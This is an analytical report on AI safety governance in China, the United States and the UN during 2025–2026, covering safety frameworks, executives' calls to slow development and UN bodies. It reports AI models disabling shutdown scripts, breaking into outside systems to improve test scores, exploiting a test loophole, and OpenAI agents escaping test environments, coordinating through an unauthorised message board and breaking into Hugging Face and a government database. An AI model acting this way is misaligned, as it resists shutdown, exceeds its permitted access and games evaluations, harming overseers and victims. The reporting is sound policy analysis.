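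Events have probably mattered at least as much as the scientists' advice. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The day before Version 3.0 was released, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) attributes Beijing's changing view to the hacking ability of the best models. The scientists had raised the subject years earlier, but an American model that could attack Chinese networks gave officials a more urgent reason to act.

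Some of this language now appears in more specific guidance. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision to the user. Version 2.0 of the framework already contained much the same principle about final decisions.

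### What companies promise and what they publish

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed six voluntary commitments released by an industry alliance that MIIT guides. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and advance research on frontier safety.

CnAISDA presented a revised list at its session of the Shanghai conference in July 2025. It added a promise to take part in international discussions and more on preventing abuse in high-risk situations, but dropped the original's references to agents and to AI that controls robots. The omission may have suited companies investing heavily in both, although no one has reported who asked for the change.

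Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. But DeepSeek was missing from the second round, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest. The company's reasons are unknown.

The commitments have produced little public information. A website summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the entries fairly generic and little help in understanding what any one company does. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, also signed an international pledge, first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk would make them act. By October 2025 none of the three had fulfilled it, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

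The CAC's compulsory tests focus on forbidden content, and outsiders have learned about some other dangerous behaviour from independent researchers. According to Thorbecke, the US-based Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a closed test environment in 2026.

The most detailed published work is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2025 by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It describes how developers can identify, measure and reduce severe risks. It turns Zhou's idea of yellow and red lines into warning signs and limits for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-copying and collusion between systems. A companion report tested 18 leading models against these lines. The framework is a guideline, so it sets no penalty for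 a company that crosses a red line.

### The limits of advice

The scientists' clearest unmet request is to slow the release of open-weight models, and it conflicts with national strategy. Three months after participants in the London meeting asked for legally fixed tests and delays, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Chinese open models are popular abroad, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Schaefer still expects stricter tests before release, because Xi also called for new AI laws.

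The advisers do not agree on this either. When Fu introduced CnAISDA, she defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that problems are easier to find in transparent models, even if misuse is also easier. The advisers also disagree about speed. Huawei's Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to go faster, while the computer scientist and investor Zhang Hongjiang wanted to move resources from making models more capable to testing them, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

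The leadership can choose whichever advice suits it, and so far it has put growth first. Despite its warnings, version 3.0 of the framework still calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Asia Society notes that no agency has been given clear power to evaluate frontier risks. It is unclear how far Xi shares the scientists' fears. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found his reference to "loss of control" new and interesting, but saw no clear sign that leaders worry about AI developing aims of its own.

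The scientists proposed a national safety body, the CAC's standards committee organised the frameworks, and an alliance under MIIT released the companies' promises. The party leadership could have blocked any of these, and the ministries could have blocked most of them. Zeng announced a network eight months before the national one appeared, which shows how much official backing matters. Developers helped to write the framework, but there is no public record of which changes they obtained.

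No scientist is known to have suffered for giving these warnings, but this is limited evidence of tolerance because the warnings rarely challenge the party. Jack Ma, by contrast, had criticized the regulators themselves. Most of the proposed remedies would give the state more control over AI, and Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

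## The 2026 call by American AI executives to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Within two days Donald Trump had rejected the idea and China's foreign ministry had dismissed it as fear-mongering. By early December no government had limited the speed of AI development, though Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some of their own work. The heads of Chinese AI companies had said almost nothing in public about the proposal.

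### The staff letter and the June essay

Employees made a similar request before the executives did. In July more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might soon automate AI research, after which models could improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace together.

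The letter asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the essential tools are for verification, which would let a company prove it is keeping a promise. But Singer says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the science is young and nobody knows what is technically possible.

Calling it a staff letter is slightly misleading, because the signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

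Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted outside bodies to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. These rules went well beyond the disclosure laws Anthropic had supported in 2025, but they would not have limited how fast companies improved their models.

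### Amodei's essay of 12 September

OpenAI said in August that it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (whether models behave as their makers intend) (Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and, in a post, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 172 million views (Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Three days later Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers (Slashdot (2026), *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*). Amodei published his essay the next day.

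In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

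There is good evidence for the acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Amodei's forecast about the internet is much more speculative.

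He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
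3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than as halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

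In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead.

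China would seem to have little reason to agree to the third step while the United States was denying it chips. Amodei seems to think the United States can safely slow down only while it is comfortably ahead. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down too.

Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". Altman said a greater focus on safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026)). He also suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)).

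### The replies in Washington

Trump responded on 13 September by likening AI's critics to "very negative forces". According to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was speaking on stage and put him on speaker, and told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

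Other officials were more measured. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted companies held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for both remarks.

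Amodei's essay rules out a halt, so Johnson was rejecting something Amodei had not proposed. But Johnson's worry about China also applies to a slowdown, since a long compulsory wait could use up much of a short American lead. Amodei's answer is to widen the lead through chip controls, the part of his plan that Beijing objects to most.

David Sacks, the investor who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, repeated the charge. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," he wrote.

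Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar thought Amodei's plan did far too little. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement. This is much closer to Amodei's concern, though Trump could veto such a ban.

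Trump made a partial concession two weeks after his post, when he and six companies signed the voluntary accord of 29 September. The accord provides for outside audits, which resemble Amodei's first step, but does not limit the speed of AI development.

### The antitrust question

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get worse products. An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly might break this rule, even if their reasons were good. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering talks on safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

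On 18 September, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for rules without breaking antitrust law, and praising a rival's essay is very different from agreeing to delay a product. Private discussions are riskier. In October Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. If the companies adopted one of them without government approval, their customers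 would have a much stronger case.

Antitrust law may also give the president some control over the companies' plans. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, notes that some people think Trump could use it to stop the companies from coordinating. A formal exemption would remove that threat, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one and preferred guidance from regulators. That seems sensible, because a broad exemption for safety talks could also shelter agreements on prices or customers.

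### The November essays

Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

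Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. This voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, presumably because Anthropic's rivals don't have to wait.

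Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost". He wanted a different kind of limit, one that would cap how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people and could be raised as safety measures improved.

An evaluator with access to a company's records could check a waiting period fairly easily, because it requires only two dates. Altman's limit would require companies to agree on how to measure a model's intelligence and what level is too high. Leicht pointed out in September that the industry had no shared definition of pacing. It could mean a cap on abilities, a limit on computing power, or a rule about how companies divide resources between running current models and building new ones. In the November essays, the two leading advocates still disagreed.

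Some critics thought Amodei was too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That is a fair criticism of what Anthropic has set up so far. In October, the company gave six METR staff employee-like access. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. However, METR cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would let the government stop training runs, so Karpf's objection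 applies less to the full plan.

By early December, companies had adopted some of the proposals themselves, but none had become law:

| Proposal | Who made it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International work on tools for pacing | Employees, July | No known US programme; Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline for AI incidents |
| Government power to block unsafe models | Amodei, June and November | Not adopted |
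| Outside evaluators inside companies | Amodei, September | Anthropic and OpenAI let them in voluntarily |
| Joint limits on the pace of progress | Amodei and Altman, September | Companies discussed proposals but announced no common limit |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei, November | Anthropic promised to wait 14 days |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar, September | Congress has not passed the bill |

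### The replies in China

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. He was answering a reporter's question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The Associated Press also described the ministry as hitting back at the call to curb China's capabilities (The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Guo's published remarks do not directly address the speed of development, though Leicht and Singer take them as a rejection of slowing down.

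The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as White House policy, even though Trump had just attacked the essay. The ministry may have believed that a leading company would speak for its government. It may also have found the essay a convenient example of American hostility.

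Global Times published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and saying its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, pointed out to the paper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

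None of the Global Times reports on the dispute quotes the head of a Chinese AI company, and no public reply is known from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek or the leaders of Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba. The closest to a reply are the remark by Huawei's Eric Xu about speeding up and the DeepSeek paper on untrustworthy agents that Liang co-wrote, and neither includes a call to slow down.

The Chinese founders' silence has several possible explanations. They have had good reason to avoid policy disputes since Jack Ma's speech, and they would have gained little by repeating what the ministries had said. A company that is trying to catch up has less reason to want a slowdown than one that is ahead. The founders may also agree with their government, but their silence is weak evidence of that.

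Scientists gave a more detailed answer on 2 December, two days after the November essays, when senior advisers discussed them at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy (International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026)).

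Drawing on the South China Morning Post, Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, rather than a few company heads, should set the speed. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements that leave room for innovation.

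Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them beforehand. It is also one of the better arguments for more time for testing.

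The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Amodei had also compared AI to aviation in June, and American regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. A system that changes its own objectives is close to what Amodei fears from recursive self-improvement. Gao and Gong rejected a general slowdown led by American companies, but their own proposals could delay particular models.

### Was the call self-serving?

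Critics in both capitals accused the executives of acting in their own interest, and Global Times quoted Sacks in support. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the newspaper's own investigation, points to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. The company reportedly wanted to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after the plan became public. Anthropic had also committed to buying computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month.

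The timing of the call proves little, because Coxon's resignation and Altman's talk to his staff came in the same week and explain the date at least as well as the share sale does. Zhang Xiaorong, the head of a Beijing research institute, told Global Times that a slowdown could let a company present weak revenue growth as responsible leadership. But telling investors that the company's main product should improve more slowly seems unlikely to raise its share price. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and had just made a profit two quarters in a row, so it had little need of an excuse. Karpf makes the better point that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

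On its own, a limit on the pace of frontier models would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, because it would mostly hold back the leading companies while those behind could keep catching up. Chip controls help them by holding back Chinese competitors whose models cost less and can be downloaded for free. Brosi Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the essay an attempt to hang on to "a vanishing market lead". That criticism fits the chip controls much better than the limit on pace.

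Anthropic had supported the controls long before it wanted to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise argues that democracies must keep their lead in computing power. The company was already asking openly for these restrictions, so it clearly did not invent the safety argument in September to get them. However, it did want to hold back its Chinese rivals before it offered to slow its own work.

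Commercial interests only partly explain Anthropic's position on China. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, and it lost customers as a result.

Liu Dian of Fudan University makes the usual argument about regulatory capture, that established companies can afford tests and audits more easily than newcomers. Amodei's June proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power, so it would exempt most small companies. It would still apply to a new company trying to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

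The companies' actions are the best test of the call. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down". The Wall Street Journal noted at the time that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, and Global Times used this against Amodei. The criticism was fair then, but it weakened in November, when Anthropic delayed its training run by six weeks without any promise that its rivals would do the same. Still, that delay is very short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

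The employees' letter is also hard to explain as a business strategy, since its signatories work for competing companies, some of which are well behind the leaders. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so they aren't disinterested either, but mixed motives would not make the danger less real.

### Would danger change China's mind?

Singer thinks China's refusal probably reflects the current rivalry, and that Beijing could change its position as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Some evidence supports this view. Chinese models have been getting closer to the best American ones, so they should soon have similar dangerous abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the models described in China's latest safety framework have already misbehaved in tests. Faisal reports that the panellists at the Hong Kong forum agreed that the industry was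 already dealing with self-improving AI.

But most of this evidence existed before Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown in December. The Chinese government could also respond to a serious accident without agreeing to a common pace. It could order the company responsible to stop, add tests to the filing process, or restrict a certain kind of agent. Each step would reduce the danger in China and leave the country free to catch up with the United States.

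The American experience also gives little support to Singer's view. The summer's break-ins by AI agents persuaded many executives, but the government's main response was a voluntary accord. If visible danger did not lead Washington to limit the pace of its own developers, we have no strong reason to expect it to lead Beijing to do so.

Singer may still be right about the direction of change. China would find it easier to discuss common tests or limits on self-improving systems if those asking for them did not also demand that it be denied chips. Its advisers have already accepted that some systems need special restrictions. Because both countries fear accidents, they might therefore reach an agreement on particular dangers well before either accepts a general limit on the pace of AI development.

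### Who could have slowed the industry

The American employees and executives who proposed the slowdown could carry out part of it without permission. Anthropic, for example, could delay a training run. A common limit among developers was much harder to achieve, because a single developer could ruin it by refusing to join, and the courts might have treated it as an illegal agreement. Congress could have solved both problems with a law, but Trump could have vetoed it. A global limit would also have needed the consent of China's leaders.

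The executives had extraordinary access but very little influence on this question. Several of the country's most powerful companies asked for rules on their own industry, and their rivals' employees agreed with them, but they got a voluntary accord that left out the limit on speed instead of a law. In the 2023 dispute over China's chatbot rules, by contrast, developers and scholars never challenged the government's main aim, and officials rewrote several clauses in their favour.

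Amodei drew some public ridicule for disagreeing with Trump, but the president dined alone with him two weeks later. Private customers, not the government, brought the antitrust suit. There are no reports that a company punished anyone for signing the employees' letter, and Coxon resigned voluntarily.

In China, Xue Lan expressed his doubts in front of colleagues who wanted to press ahead, and he is not known to have faced any consequences. He raised a technical problem and did not criticise the ministries. No head of a Chinese AI company is known to have supported a slowdown, so it is impossible to tell what would have happened to one who did.

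## The United Nations: the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the executives' appeal

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for common tests of frontier AI and a system for reporting accidents. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had asked AI companies to slow down. The American representative rejected any new global structure for governing AI. China's ambassador wanted the UN to take the lead but insisted that every country may choose its own technology. No head of a Chinese AI company spoke. The UN's two new AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, cannot give orders to governments or companies.

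### What the UN can decide

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations and are not legally binding, but it can create and fund new bodies. The United States and China still have some leverage over those bodies because together they are responsible for about 42 percent of the UN's regular budget, and either can pay late.

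The Security Council can bind every member state. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. In 2004 the Council required all countries to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could do something similar for AI, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

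The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so neither country can use it to keep AI off the Council's agenda. The presidency rotates every month, and the president can call a meeting and propose outside speakers. This is how company executives can address a body of governments.

The UN has no direct power over companies. Even a binding decision would reach OpenAI or DeepSeek only through American or Chinese law.

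### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States wrote the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The Assembly asked governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, help poorer countries benefit from it, and protect people's rights online as they do offline. It also asked them not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law.

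China followed on 1 July with a resolution on "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills and equipment. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, presented it (CGTN, *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA*, 2024). More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution called for richer countries to share knowledge and training, and for an open and non-discriminatory business environment.

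Each government left out what would have embarrassed it. The American resolution did not mention Washington's restrictions on chip exports, which were probably the target of the Chinese resolution's phrase about non-discriminatory business. The Chinese resolution had no clause like the American one on AI that violates human rights, an awkward subject for a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship. Both resolutions excluded military uses, which diplomats discuss separately, and neither set limits on frontier models.

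The two texts show that American and Chinese diplomats could work together in 2024. They are weaker evidence that the rivals can agree on AI, although they are sometimes taken as proof of it. China co-sponsored the human rights clause without changing its surveillance, and the United States accepted the line on non-discrimination without lifting its chip controls. A resolution with no legal force is easy to agree to. There is also no public evidence that an AI company got the wording of either text changed.

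### The Scientific Panel

The idea for the Panel and the Dialogue came from an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its membership reflected how differently the two countries treat their developers. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group, and its members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. The two members from China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the law professor Zhang Linghan, were both academics. Zhang later helped draft China's safety standard for chatbots.

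Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the group's 2024 report proposed institutions, while earlier UN work had mostly proposed principles. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had suggested an international panel, so they are not neutral judges of the result.

In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote. Its forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel's job is to synthesize existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. It can also issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. It has no power to inspect a model or demand a company's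 records.

Guterres chose forty people from more than 2,600 candidates and sent the list to the Assembly, which approved it by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

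The American objection seems overstated, since a panel that summarises research cannot dictate anything. It makes more sense as a worry that a respected scientific report can become the basis for negotiations that Washington does not want.

Two Americans joined the Panel even though their government had voted against the whole list of members. They are the computer scientists Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, so the Panel is open to people with a background in industry, but companies have no seats. Serving in a "personal capacity" probably means less for Song and Wang than for the Americans, since the Communist Party oversees the institutions that employ Chinese scientists.

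The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Hickok and colleagues write that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions, and stressed an urgent need for guardrails. These concerns are broader than Amodei's and Altman's main ones.

The Panel addressed loss of control in a September brief on AI agents. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face. The Panel published the brief about two months after the break-in, which is fast for the UN.

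The choice of case also suggests a problem with the available evidence. Outsiders know a fair amount about American failures because companies, victims and independent researchers have published accounts of them, but the CAC does not publish the results of its tests on Chinese chatbots. A panel that relies on published research will therefore find more to write about OpenAI than about DeepSeek, however fair its members try to be. American officials who already distrust the Panel could easily see this as bias.

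### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, academics and campaigners. The Assembly created it in the same resolution as the Panel, which presents its report there. Member states lead the discussion, and the chairs summarise it. Governments do not have to negotiate a binding text, and nobody votes on rules for frontier models.

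The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres opened it and announced four initiatives: a pledge on child safety, a network for sharing expertise with poorer countries, a Global Fund for AI, and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental costs. He had earlier set a target of $3 billion for the fund, a small sum in an industry where a single computing contract can exceed $100 billion. None of the four initiatives would give the UN information about what a frontier model can do or how a company controls it.

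Hickok and colleagues see the two bodies as part of a growing convergence around human rights and inclusion, but the American vote in February is hard to reconcile with that view. It fits the other governments better, most of which have no frontier developer and want a say in a technology that others build.

The next session is due in New York in 2027. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to raise money for the fund and decide how hard to press the reluctant Americans. The United States and China have more direct influence over the choice of his successor than over the Panel, because the Security Council recommends the Secretary-General and each can veto a candidate.

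### The appeal of 23 September

France called a high-level meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" during its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the dangers of increasingly capable models, including loss of human control.

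The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for peace and security, not for technology in general, so France had to explain why AI was the Council's business. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that some of them will use it to attack others. The summer's break-ins made this argument easier to make. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

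Four people briefed the Council before its members spoke. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video link. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

Bengio was the harshest critic of the developers. In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI. He also wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system.

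The licensing proposal put Bengio in a slightly awkward position, because the Panel he co-chairs may not prescribe policy and he was asking for one of the strongest policies available. He was presumably giving his own opinion, as a scientist is entitled to. But Washington had already accused the Panel of overreach, and his campaigning for licences made that accusation easier to repeat.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the three executives wanted. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also asked for a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts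 and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another about new weaknesses.

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted democratic governments to shape those decisions, and countries to cooperate even as they compete.

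Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He proposed three kinds of cooperation, starting with the easiest:

1. Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Systems that let states assess what frontier models can do and verify that others are keeping their commitments.
3. Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

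According to Xinhua, Delangue worried less about powerful AI than about unequal access to it. He thought the biggest danger was that attackers might have stronger AI than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries stronger AI than everyone else. He suggested requiring companies to share full traces from their agents, which record each step an agent took. He also criticised science-fiction imagery and wanted more use of open-source AI. His company makes its money from a platform for sharing open-source models, but it had also just been hacked, which may help explain his proposal, since victims would want full traces of an attack.

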